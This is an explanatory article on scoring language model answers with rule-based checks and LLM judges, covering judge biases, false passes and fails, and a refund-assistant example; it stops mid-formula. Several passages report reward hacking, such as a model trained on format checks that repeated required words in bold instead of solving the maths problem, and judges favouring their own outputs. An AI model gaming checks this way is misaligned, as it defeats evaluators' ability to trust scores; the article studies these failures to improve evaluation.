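# Scoring open-ended language model answers with deterministic checks and with LLM judges

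## What is being scored, and the two ways to score it

Evaluating the replies, summaries, explanations and code that language models write means turning each text into a score. A multiple-choice question has one correct letter, which a program can compare with the model's answer. An open-ended question has no such key, because many different texts would answer it properly, and each can be good in one respect and bad in another. Two methods can score such answers without asking a person every time. One is a program that applies a fixed rule, called a deterministic check here. The other is a second language model that grades the first one's answer, known as a large language model (LLM) judge.

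An exact comparison with a stored answer can reject a correct one. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of "The capital is Madison" and "Madison", which are different strings but may both answer the same question correctly. He also describes three responses to a request for a three-bullet summary of a technical report. One is accurate but omits the report's main limitation, another covers everything but uses five bullets, and a third is tidy but gets a number wrong. A single mark of right or wrong doesn't show these differences. An average can be worse, because good style and coverage can outweigh a false central claim.

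Now take an online shop whose assistant, a language model, answers 1,000 refund questions from customers. Each reply must do four things:

- state the right refund amount
- link to the right policy page
- stay under 150 words
- explain the decision clearly

Suppose a customer returned a $60 kettle after 40 days, and the shop refunds half the price after the first 30 days, so the correct refund is $30. An acceptable reply can state the $30 and then give the reason, or start from the purchase date and work toward the $30. A reply can also meet the first three requirements, with the $30, the right link and only 40 words, but fail the last because it otherwise tells the customer only that the claim is "partially approved under section 4.2".

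### The check and the judge

A deterministic check is a program that returns the same verdict on the same answer every time and doesn't use a language model. Typical checks run generated code against tests, confirm that a data file has the required fields, or compare a number with the correct one within a tolerance. For the shop, a program can count the words in a reply and compare its link with the one on file for that kind of case. A deterministic check can still be wrong, because a program with a bug will repeat the same error every time it scores the same answer.

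For the LLM judge, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a formal definition:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material to grade, $C$ is the context around it (mostly the instructions in the prompt), $\oplus$ joins the two, $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model's probability distribution over what text comes next, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. In the refund case, $x$ is the assistant's reply, while $C$ holds the customer's question, the policy and a description of a clear explanation. Under this very general definition, the verdict is text the model generates, so rewording $C$ or swapping the model changes how the shop measures its replies.

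In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for clarity. In pairwise scoring, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pointwise grades may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Five candidate assistants make 10 pairs and twenty make 190, and the judge must compare each pair on all 1,000 questions. A pairwise win also shows only that one answer was better than the other, and both may be confusing.

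Criterion scoring splits the answer into separate requirements, and the judge returns yes or no on each. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes this approach as increasingly popular. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 such criteria across 5,000 test cases. Criterion scoring suits the shop well because staff can see from a failed criterion what to repair, and because a program can check some of the four requirements while a judge checks the rest.

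### A repeatable judge is still a judge

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each next word. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable word. In theory, an LLM judge at this setting should always give the same verdict for the same prompt, but that does not necessarily make it a deterministic check.

In practice, hosted models are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The amount of variation depends on the model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran four judges at temperature zero with the model version held fixed, and the share of verdicts that varied ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and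 GPT-5.4 Pro each marked the same 15 items from a Thai bar exam three times, and only Claude Opus 4.6 was effectively deterministic.

Even an LLM judge that always gave the same answer the same score would differ from a deterministic check, because its score would still be a model's prediction about the answer. Anyone can read a word counter's rule and know beforehand what result it will give for a 151-word reply, but reading a prompt about clarity isn't enough to know how the model will score the kettle reply.

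Reliability is how well scores reproduce when someone repeats the measurement, whether or not the scores are right. Validity is whether the scores measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, tie each property to a kind of error. Random error scatters repeated measurements and reduces reliability, while systematic error shifts them all in one direction and reduces validity. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic error.

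*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but useless. The paper's experiment found a milder version of this problem in seven models that judged whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. When an edit changed only the claim's style, the judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit changed how far the claim reached or how firmly it committed, which should have changed the verdict, they reacted only 31.9% of the time. These judges would have scored very well on a test of stability alone. The experiment covered only one subtle quality, and judges may well do better on more obvious ones.

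Essay grading shows the systematic push more directly. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below them, a 219-point spread in what examiners call severity. Yet all twelve correlated with the human scores about equally well (0.47 to 0.56), because correlation ignores a constant offset. Most of the judges also scored very consistently across repeated runs, and Sunkavalli notes that rerunning such a judge makes its estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

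A judge can also answer its question correctly and still produce an invalid score if it was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study designed to count false statements that AI agents asserted while working in teams. The scoring instead counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report that a teammate had made an error. Three capable judge models reproduced the faulty measurement when their labels went through the same scoring, so a better judge would not have helped.

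Deterministic checks can fail in the same way. If the shop's program only confirms that the link opens, it is perfectly reliable but measures the wrong thing, because the link was required to open the *right* policy page.

### False passes and false fails

For yes-or-no verdicts there are exactly two ways to be wrong. A false pass accepts an answer that should be rejected, and a false fail rejects one that should be accepted. Both need some trusted reference, usually careful human verdicts. Suppose people read all 1,000 refund replies and find 800 explanations clear and 200 unclear, and an LLM judge then grades the same replies:

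| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, according to people | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Unclear, according to people | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the scorer passes, here 760 out of 800, or 95%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. This judge makes 40 false fails and 50 false passes.

A published error rate depends on which answers it is a percentage of. The 50 false passes are 25% of the unclear replies but 5% of all replies. Pombal and colleagues divide by the bad answers alone, while Sunkavalli divides by all the essays and reports that one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of them when the pass mark was 600 points.

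In the table, the judge passes 810 replies, so the shop would report that 81% of its explanations are clear. That is close to the true figure of 80%, but it hides 90 wrong verdicts that mostly cancel out. Totals can also hide instability. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then ran the identical setup again at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Someone who only wants the total could accept that, but the shop cannot if it plans to send the failed replies back for rewriting.

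Scores on a scale need other statistics, mainly quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

### How judges took over, and their known biases

Before LLM judges, researchers mostly scored generated text by word overlap. The metrics BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text written by a person, so they penalise a good answer that uses different words. In 2016 *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* compared such metrics with people's ratings of chatbot replies and found a small positive correlation on Twitter conversations and none on technical ones. Other metrics, catalogued in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025), compare the meaning of texts numerically or use a network trained on human ratings. In 2023 Zheng and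 colleagues had GPT-4 grade chat assistants and reported over 80% agreement with human preferences, the same level as between humans. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found LLM judges in under 1% of those from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, ahead of human evaluation at 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people. BLEU and ROUGE are still in use.

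The 2023 paper also named three biases, and later work has added many more. The main ones are:

| Bias | What sways the verdict |
|---|---|
| Position | which of two answers comes first |
| Length | padding that adds no content |
| Self-preference | the judge's own model wrote the answer |
| Model name | a label attributing the answer to a famous model |
| Majority | a claim that most people prefer this answer |
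| Authority | a citation, even an invented one |
| Tone | cheerful, sad, angry or fearful wording |
| Distraction | an irrelevant detail |
| Overlooked flaws | a correct result that covers for broken reasoning |
| Identity | a note that the author belongs to some group |

Much of the folklore about LLM judges' biases comes from old models. When Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by showing judges two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave consistent results only 65% of the time, and an early Claude only 24%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated this kind of test on five judges from 2026. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than a plain rerun did, compared with 37 and 21 more for two judges from 2024. Some judges still have a strong position bias, though. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman,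 Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero, and the small model Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeatability (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and the worst position bias. It picked the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an even-handed judge.

Judges' preference for long answers has changed even more. In 2023, pasting a rephrased copy of a list in front of the original made GPT-3.5 wrongly prefer the longer answer in 91% of cases. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that several models favoured expanded answers, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of the 2026 judges they tested marked down a better answer when it was padded. Correcting for a preference for long answers may therefore shift scores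 in the wrong direction.

Tone and citations still affect how LLM judges score answers. On questions with a definite answer, emotional rewrites and padding together lowered the accuracy of the five 2026 judges from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of these effects may be justified, since an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, and some of the invented citations that counted against answers were implausible.

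The 2023 data could not settle whether judges are biased towards their own answers, because a judge may favour them for being better. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas". They took only criteria that an answer had objectively failed, and compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers as the others. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, at 97%, and a ratio between two small error rates can get very large, so that number needs some care. On simple formatting instructions, the effect was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. A majority vote among a panel of different models reduced the bias but did not remove it. If the shop's assistant and its judge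 are the same model, false passes are the errors to watch for.

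## Deciding which requirements a program can check

A deterministic check suits a requirement under two conditions. First, a program must be able to compute the verdict from the answer itself, a stored reference, or the state of the environment in which the model acted. Second, passing the check must imply the quality that the evaluators will claim. A word counter meets both conditions if the claim is "the reply is under 150 words". If the claim is "the reply is concise", it meets only the first, because a 140-word reply can be mostly padding. The evaluators could then find a better check or claim only that the reply is under 150 words.

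Here is how the shop's four requirements come out:

| Requirement | What a program can compare | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | the word count with 150 | nothing, once the shop has defined a word |
| Right policy page | the link with the one on file for the case | whether the text describes that policy correctly |
| Right refund amount | the stated amount with one computed from price and dates | whether the program picked out the right number |
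| Clear explanation | nothing suitable | everything |

The refund amount is hard to check with a program. A good reply about the kettle may mention $60, $30, 40 days and 30 days. A program that searches for "$30" anywhere in the reply would wrongly pass "We can no longer offer you the $30" and would fail the correct reply "You will get back half of the $60 you paid".

The judge scores clarity. A program could measure sentence length or look for the word "because", but the reply that gives only "partially approved under section 4.2" is unclear despite its short sentences, and adding "because" wouldn't help the customer much.

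### Format and length

The best-known checks of this kind come from IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as "no commas" or "at least 400 words". The benchmark excludes instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard for meeting them is unclear.

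Even simple checks can wrongly fail a response. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks make an exact text match fail. IFEval therefore also has a loose score, which checks eight versions of each response. These are the original and versions without the bold marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any version passes. This removes some false fails but can add false passes, because deleting the first line may bring an overlong answer under its limit. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

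By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types, so they wrote 58 new ones for a benchmark called IFBench. They kept only constraints they could easily check with a Python function, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench's 300 prompts.

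Scores have since risen a lot, and Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first, at 83.3%. But the scores don't follow general ability very closely. Ai2 (2026), which created IFBench, reported in May that the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was then near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index.

An answer can follow the required format and still be bad, which becomes obvious when developers train a model to pass the checks. Pyatkin and colleagues used such checks as the reward in training. One over-trained model was asked to solve a maths problem about a flower shop, include certain words and highlight some sections. It repeated the required words in bold, over and over, and did not attempt the maths. They also had GPT-4.1 judge how well answers met the underlying request, ignoring the constraints, and it scored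 the model from before this training higher.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, saw the same thing when they trained a small model on IFBench's companion training set. The reward reached its maximum while the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, attaches each constraint to one section of a document and adds content requirements, which an LLM judge scores. Training on LIFT-Bench's matching data did not cause answer length to collapse. However, the judge's F1 score against human verdicts was only 0.73 (F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect).

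A correct check can also measure something narrower than its name suggests. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length, between 5 and 12 words, and varied only the wording of the instruction. Nine models complied 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" but only 33.8% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". In a related comparison of eleven models, the phrasing "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of the model pairs that had a clear order under both phrasings. A benchmark with one phrasing per rule therefore also measures how well models handle that phrasing. Very short exact counts are an unusual task, so the effect may well be smaller for a limit such as "under 150 words".

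### Numbers and formulas

Comparing the text of two mathematical answers is often too strict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats 64, 64.0 and 64.00 as the same answer on one dataset. On another, it treats three ways of typesetting ½ as equal but rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is a fraction. Raschka advises deciding on such rules in advance rather than adjusting them after seeing the model's mistakes.

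*Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a more forgiving procedure for competition mathematics:

1. Take the answer from the last box in the response, or from an explicit phrase such as "the final answer is". Never fall back on the last number in the text, because a number from the working may match by luck.
2. Remove units and currency symbols from both answers, and write fractions and roots in a standard form.
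3. If both are now plain numbers, accept a difference of up to $10^{-6}$.
4. Otherwise, turn both into algebraic expressions, subtract one from the other and simplify. Accept the answer if the result is zero.

If the reference is $(x+1)^2$ and the model writes $x^2+2x+1$, step 4 gives

$$(x+1)^2 - (x^2+2x+1) = 0$$

and the answer passes. Simplification can take very long on strange expressions, so the procedure stops each attempt after five seconds.

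Another way is to substitute numbers for the variables and check whether both sides are equal. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) does this to catch errors while a model is still reasoning. The check takes little compute, but agreement at a few values isn't a proof. The expression $x(x-1)(x-2)$ equals 0 at $x=0$, $1$ and $2$, but equals 6 at $x=3$, so a program that tried only 0, 1 and 2 would wrongly treat it as zero everywhere.

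That checker can also return "not evaluable" or "timeout". This is worth copying because a scorer limited to pass and fail must fail any answer it can't process. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) also gives an LLM judge every answer that the algebra program marked wrong. The judge can restore correct answers that the program rejected, but it can't catch wrong answers that the program accepted, because it isn't given them.

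### Code, records and tool calls

A program can test what code does by running it, without comparing its text to a reference. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, a model gets the code as it was before the fix and writes a patch. As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark runs two sets of tests on the patched code. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass after the patch. The "pass-to-pass" tests already pass on the old code and should still pass, so they catch patches that fix the bug but break something else.

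A patch that passes these tests behaves correctly in the situations they cover, but the project might still reject it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the bug.

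Reviewers are also inconsistent, and these maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged. METR already adjusted its estimate of one half for this. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's models may do better. The tests can be faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

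When a model works as an agent, graders should often score what it changed. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of office workflows that Artificial Analysis runs, grades agents on the final state of the databases they worked in. Suppose the shop lets its assistant issue refunds itself. A program can check the payment records for exactly one new refund, of $30, on the right order, whereas the message "I have refunded $30" doesn't prove that any money moved. The program should also confirm that nothing else changed. Otherwise, an agent that refunded the kettle but also cancelled the customer's other order would pass.

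The final records may not show how the agent got there. If the shop requires an identity check before any refund, an agent that skipped it could leave the same payment record as one that didn't. For this a program can compare the agent's tool calls (its requests to run particular functions) with a reference sequence:

1. verify the customer's identity
2. look up the order
3. look up the refund policy
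4. issue a refund of $30

Strict matching would fail an agent that read the policy before the order, though either sequence is harmless. A better rule requires the identity check to come before the refund and the order number and amount to be right, but allows the two lookups in either sequence. Even then, a match shows only that the agent made the right requests. The payment system may have rejected the refund, so the shop would also want to check the records to see whether it went through.

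### Machine-checked proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model writes a proof in a formal language and a program verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. This is about as strong as a check can get, because a pass implies that the formal statement is true even if the proof runs to thousands of lines that no person reads.

One remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the question someone meant to ask. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so $3-5$ is 0 and $3-5+5$ is 5. The rule $a-b+b=a$ is then false if someone carelessly states it for natural numbers, and a model would fail for not proving it. Lean also accepts unfinished proofs that contain the placeholder `sorry`, giving only a warning, so the scorer has to reject them itself.

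### Changing the task to make it checkable

The shop can make the refund amount much easier to check by asking the assistant to return it in a separate field, `refund_amount`, along with its message to the customer. The program can then compare that field with 30 without having to identify which number in the message is the refund. Raschka recommends parsing such structured output and comparing the required fields, since two objects in JSON, a common format for structured data, can differ in spacing and order but mean the same thing.

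But the customer sees only the message. The field could contain 30 while the assistant promises $60 in the message, and the reply would still pass. The shop could avoid this by having its software insert the amount from the field into a fixed sentence in the message. The check then covers the amount the customer sees, but the replies will sound more like form letters, and the shop will no longer be testing whether the assistant can state the amount correctly itself.

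Requiring a field also tests formatting. In *Auditing the Judge*, a response that doesn't put its final answer in a box counts as wrong, even if the right number is in its last sentence. That is fair if other software will read the box, but it is too harsh as a measure of mathematical ability. Counting missing fields separately from wrong values would at least show which problem a model has.

The larger problem is that relying on programs to check answers limits what an evaluation can ask. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that the benchmark FrontierMath includes only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that the algebra library SymPy can represent, which narrows the range of problems. The paper instead used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract and compare the final answers, and this judge performed almost identically to human graders. So for short answers with a known reference,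 it may not be worth restricting the task to what a program can check. Pyatkin and colleagues also admit that their constraints can seem unnatural, and that many constraints real users set have no easily verifiable answer.

### Three layers of scoring in one benchmark

Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, used several of these methods together. Form is a programming language in which particle physicists manipulate very large formulas. He trained a small model to write it and compared that model with much larger ones, choosing the scoring method according to how precisely each task fixed its answer:

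- For 664 fully specified computations, the program's output had to match the expected output exactly.
- For 100 open instructions and 44 tutorial exercises, the program only had to compile and run without error.
- For 32 complex tasks, an LLM judge scored two to six verifiable requirements per task. It also had a fact sheet of Form's real functions, so that it wouldn't give credit for invented ones.

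He then went back to the tasks in the last two groups and, where the reference gave a definite result, checked whether the programs had computed the right thing. Form itself subtracted the generated result from the reference and tested whether the difference was zero. These are the results for the small trained model and for GLM-5.3, which had a syntax guide to help it:

| Tasks | What counts as a pass | Small trained model | GLM-5.3 |
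|---|---|---|---|
| 664 computations | output matches | 97.7% | 67.8% |
| 100 open instructions | program runs | 83.0% | 65.0% |
| 89 of those | result matches reference | 18.0% | 5.6% |
| 44 tutorial exercises | program runs | 43.2% | 54.5% |
| 41 of those | result matches reference | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| 32 complex tasks | judge finds every requirement met | 56.2% | 65.6% |
| 22 of those | result matches reference | 50.0% | 59.1% |

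Some of the running programs were wrong, but the drop from 83.0% to 18.0% overstates how many, because many of the instructions did not say exactly what to compute. In one case, the reference answer multiplied the result by a symbol that the instruction never mentioned, so a reasonable program would fail. The true share of correct programs lies somewhere between the two figures, and neither check shows where. Chargeishvili adds that his model's training data came from the same process as the references, so the model may have learned some of their arbitrary conventions.

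This explanation doesn't apply to the tutorial exercises, because their references fully specify them. On these exercises, GLM-5.3 wrote 24 programs that ran, of which 8 were correct. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, wrote only 14 that ran, of which 9 were correct. A check of whether the code runs would therefore put GLM-5.3 well ahead, even though the two models wrote about the same number of correct programs.

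The judge, GLM-5.2, did well by comparison. On the 22 complex tasks with a definite result, it passed 38 programs from three of the models, and the zero-difference check confirmed 36 of them. But it wrongly rejected at least one of its own 32 programs, since it passed only 10 and the check confirmed 11 on those 22 tasks alone. The other ten tasks let the model choose its own polynomial, so they have no single right output. These tasks most needed a judge, but the benchmark has no independent check of its verdicts on them.

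### Similarity scores that repeat perfectly

A program can score the explanations in the refund replies by their similarity to a good reply written by a person, and it will return the same number every time. However, a reply that states the wrong refund can still pass, because "You will receive $60" is almost identical to "You will receive $30".

Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (*RECOM*, 2026) tested how informative similarity scores are for open-ended answers. They took 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, had five small open models answer each one, and compared the answers with the replies people had posted. As a baseline, they scored each set of replies against an answer to a different question. A useful metric should distinguish real answers from these mismatched ones, and better models from worse ones.

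They measured both abilities with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_1 - \text{mean}_2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

Cosine similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares their directions, was very good at spotting mismatched answers. Real answers averaged about 29% and mismatched ones about 5%, a $d$ of around 2. But all five models scored between 28.6% and 29.2%, with every $d$ between them below 0.1, so a high score showed little more than that an answer was on topic.

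BERTScore, which matches each word with the most similar word in the reference, seems to have separated the models mainly by the length of their answers. Its precision score, which measures how well the reference covers the words of the answer, separated them by a $d$ of up to 0.63. The ranking ran almost exactly from the model with the shortest answers (12 words on average) to those with the longest (about 33). A short answer has fewer words that can fail to match. When the researchers removed the effect of length statistically, $d$ fell from 0.63 to 0.09. MoverScore, a related metric, kept most of its separation, with a $d$ of 0.34, but was worse than cosine similarity at detecting mismatched answers.

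Raw scores can also mislead. The models' combined BERTScores were around 86%, only slightly above the 84% for mismatched answers. Anyone who reports such a score should also report this kind of baseline.

These results don't prove that the metrics missed real differences in quality, because the study had no human ratings of the answers and the five models may have been about equally good. Three LLM judges also found only weak differences between the models, which fits that explanation. Testing the metrics on models with a known gap in quality would settle the question. For the shop, a similarity score might still catch a reply that answers the wrong customer's question, but there is no good reason to treat it as a measure of clarity.

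## Testing a check for false passes and false fails

A program that checks answers can have bugs like any other program, so the evaluators should run it on answers whose correct verdict they already know. To find false fails, they need correct answers written in many different ways. To find false passes, they need wrong answers that look right. Here is a small test set for the shop's refund amount, run against a crude check that searches the reply for "$30":

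| Reply | Correct verdict | Crude check |
|---|---|---|
| "We will refund $30." | pass | pass |
| "You will receive $30.00 within a week." | pass | pass |
| "We will refund 30 dollars." | pass | fail |
| "Your refund comes to USD 30." | pass | fail |
| "We will refund $60." | fail | fail |
| "We will refund $300." | fail | pass |
| "We will refund $30, minus a $10 handling fee." | fail | pass |
| "A refund of $30 is not possible." | fail | pass |

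The check passes two of the four good replies and fails one of the four bad ones, so its sensitivity is 50% and its specificity is 25%. The "$300" reply passes because it contains the characters "$30".

These two percentages are a poor guide to the check's error rates on ordinary replies, because someone picked the hard cases on purpose. To estimate those rates, people have to label a fairly large random sample of the assistant's actual replies. If the sample contains only 20 replies with wrong amounts, a check that wrongly passes 14% of such replies would still fail all 20 about one time in twenty, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$.

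*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how the coding company Cognition builds such cases for its benchmark. Each task's writer first tries to pass with an incomplete solution, as a lazy or adversarial programmer might. The writer then submits a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the scoring is too rigid.

The test set can also have gaps. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods that would work for the shop too. The first is to run three useless checks on the test set, one that passes everything, one that fails everything, and one that passes only the stored reference answer. Each should give at least one wrong verdict. The second is mutation testing, which removes one condition from the real check and reruns the test set. If no verdict changes, the test set has no case for that condition.

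### Why answer matching fails correct answers

A rule that compares an answer with a stored reference covers only the variations its programmer thought of. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the effect of this limitation in mathematics. They took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, collected 8,000 model answers, and had GPT-4o decide whether each one matched the reference. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, and their labels agreed very closely with GPT-4o's (0.93 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect).

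The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They also tried a fifth dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, which comes from the General-Reasoner project and covers subjects such as physics and finance. These are the sensitivities:

| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 92% | 95% | 95% |
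| DeepscaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Verl's checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret formulas. But even a checker that interprets formulas can miss context and fail an answer equivalent to the reference. In one example, the model's answer of 45° failed against the reference $\pi/4$. In another, $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ failed against $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose 4 things from $n$.

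These checkers' precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, was at least 98% everywhere. But when most answers are correct, precision can be higher than specificity, the share of wrong answers that a checker fails. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker passes 792 of those and 8 of the 100 wrong ones. Its precision is 99%, but its specificity is 92%.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for false fails by having two language models recheck 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had failed. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. The most common cause of the false fails was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting (such as a missing space) and notation (such as an interval written as an inequality).

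The 38.5% is a share of the failed answers, so it isn't the false-fail rate. The dataset has about a million answers, four for each of about 250,000 problems. If the checker passed most of the others and they were nearly all correct, it wrongly failed roughly 10% of the correct answers. The true rate could be higher, because the study left out answers without a box around the result and counted a correct answer only if both language models recognised it as correct.

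### How uneven false fails change a ranking

If a check wrongly fails 10% of every system's correct answers, all the scores are too low, but the systems stay in the right order (as long as there are no false passes). The order can change when the false-fail rate differs between systems.

Say the shop compares two assistants on 1,000 refund questions. Assistant A gets the amount right more often, but it tends to write "30 dollars", which the check can't parse. The check produces no false passes.

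| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct amounts | 800 | 760 |
| Correct amounts that the check fails | 120 (15%) | 38 (5%) |
| Reported score | 68.0% | 72.2% |

A is the better assistant by 4 points, but the shop would choose B. If the shop had tested its check on both assistants' replies mixed together, it would have found 158 false fails among 1,560 correct amounts, or about 10%. It would not have seen that the rate differed between the assistants. If the rate had been exactly 10% for each, A would have scored 72.0% and B 68.4%, and the shop would have ranked them correctly.

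In general, if $p$ is a system's true share of correct answers and $s$ is the check's sensitivity on that system, A falls behind B whenever

$$s_A \, p_A < s_B \, p_B$$

Here the two products are $0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$ and $0.95 \times 0.76 = 0.722$. So the shop should estimate sensitivity separately for each assistant, which would also let it correct the scores.

Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker's sensitivity fell to 92% on average for the answers of two reasoning models, well below its level for weaker models. They attribute this to harder questions that only the stronger models solve, whose answers are more complicated to match. A rule-based checker may therefore reject correct answers from the best models most often.

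### LLM judges often err in the other direction

The obvious alternative is to give an LLM judge the reference and ask whether the answer matches it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, mostly from research that uses the scores as rewards in training. These are some of the rates they collected:

| Scorer | Tested on | False passes | False fails |
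|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| LLM judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B reward model | answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak LLM judge | medical criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak LLM judge | science criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

A reward model is a model trained to output a score. The rows come from different studies with different references, so only the two MATH-500 rows, which come from the same study, can be compared fairly. In those rows, the judge did worse on both false passes and false fails.

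Judges mostly err towards passing answers, but the AceMath row is an exception. Rules can also pass wrong answers. For example, one mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, presumably because it allowed a small relative error. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what the scorer checks and who built it.

A checker's settings also matter a lot. In one audit, four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats the checker was supposed to handle. An evaluation that reports only that it used a rule-based checker therefore omits important information about the checker's configuration.

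Some LLM judges also accept answers that are empty or meaningless, so a test set for a judge should include a few.

### A rule first, then a judge

The usual remedy is to apply the rule first and have an LLM judge score only the answers that the rule fails, as the SageMath evaluation did. This method is attractive because the rule's passes are mostly reliable and cost almost nothing.

Let $s_R$ and $f_R$ be the rule's sensitivity and false-pass rate. Let $s_J$ and $f_J$ be the judge's sensitivity and false-pass rate on the answers that the rule has failed. The combination then has sensitivity $s$ and false-pass rate $f$:

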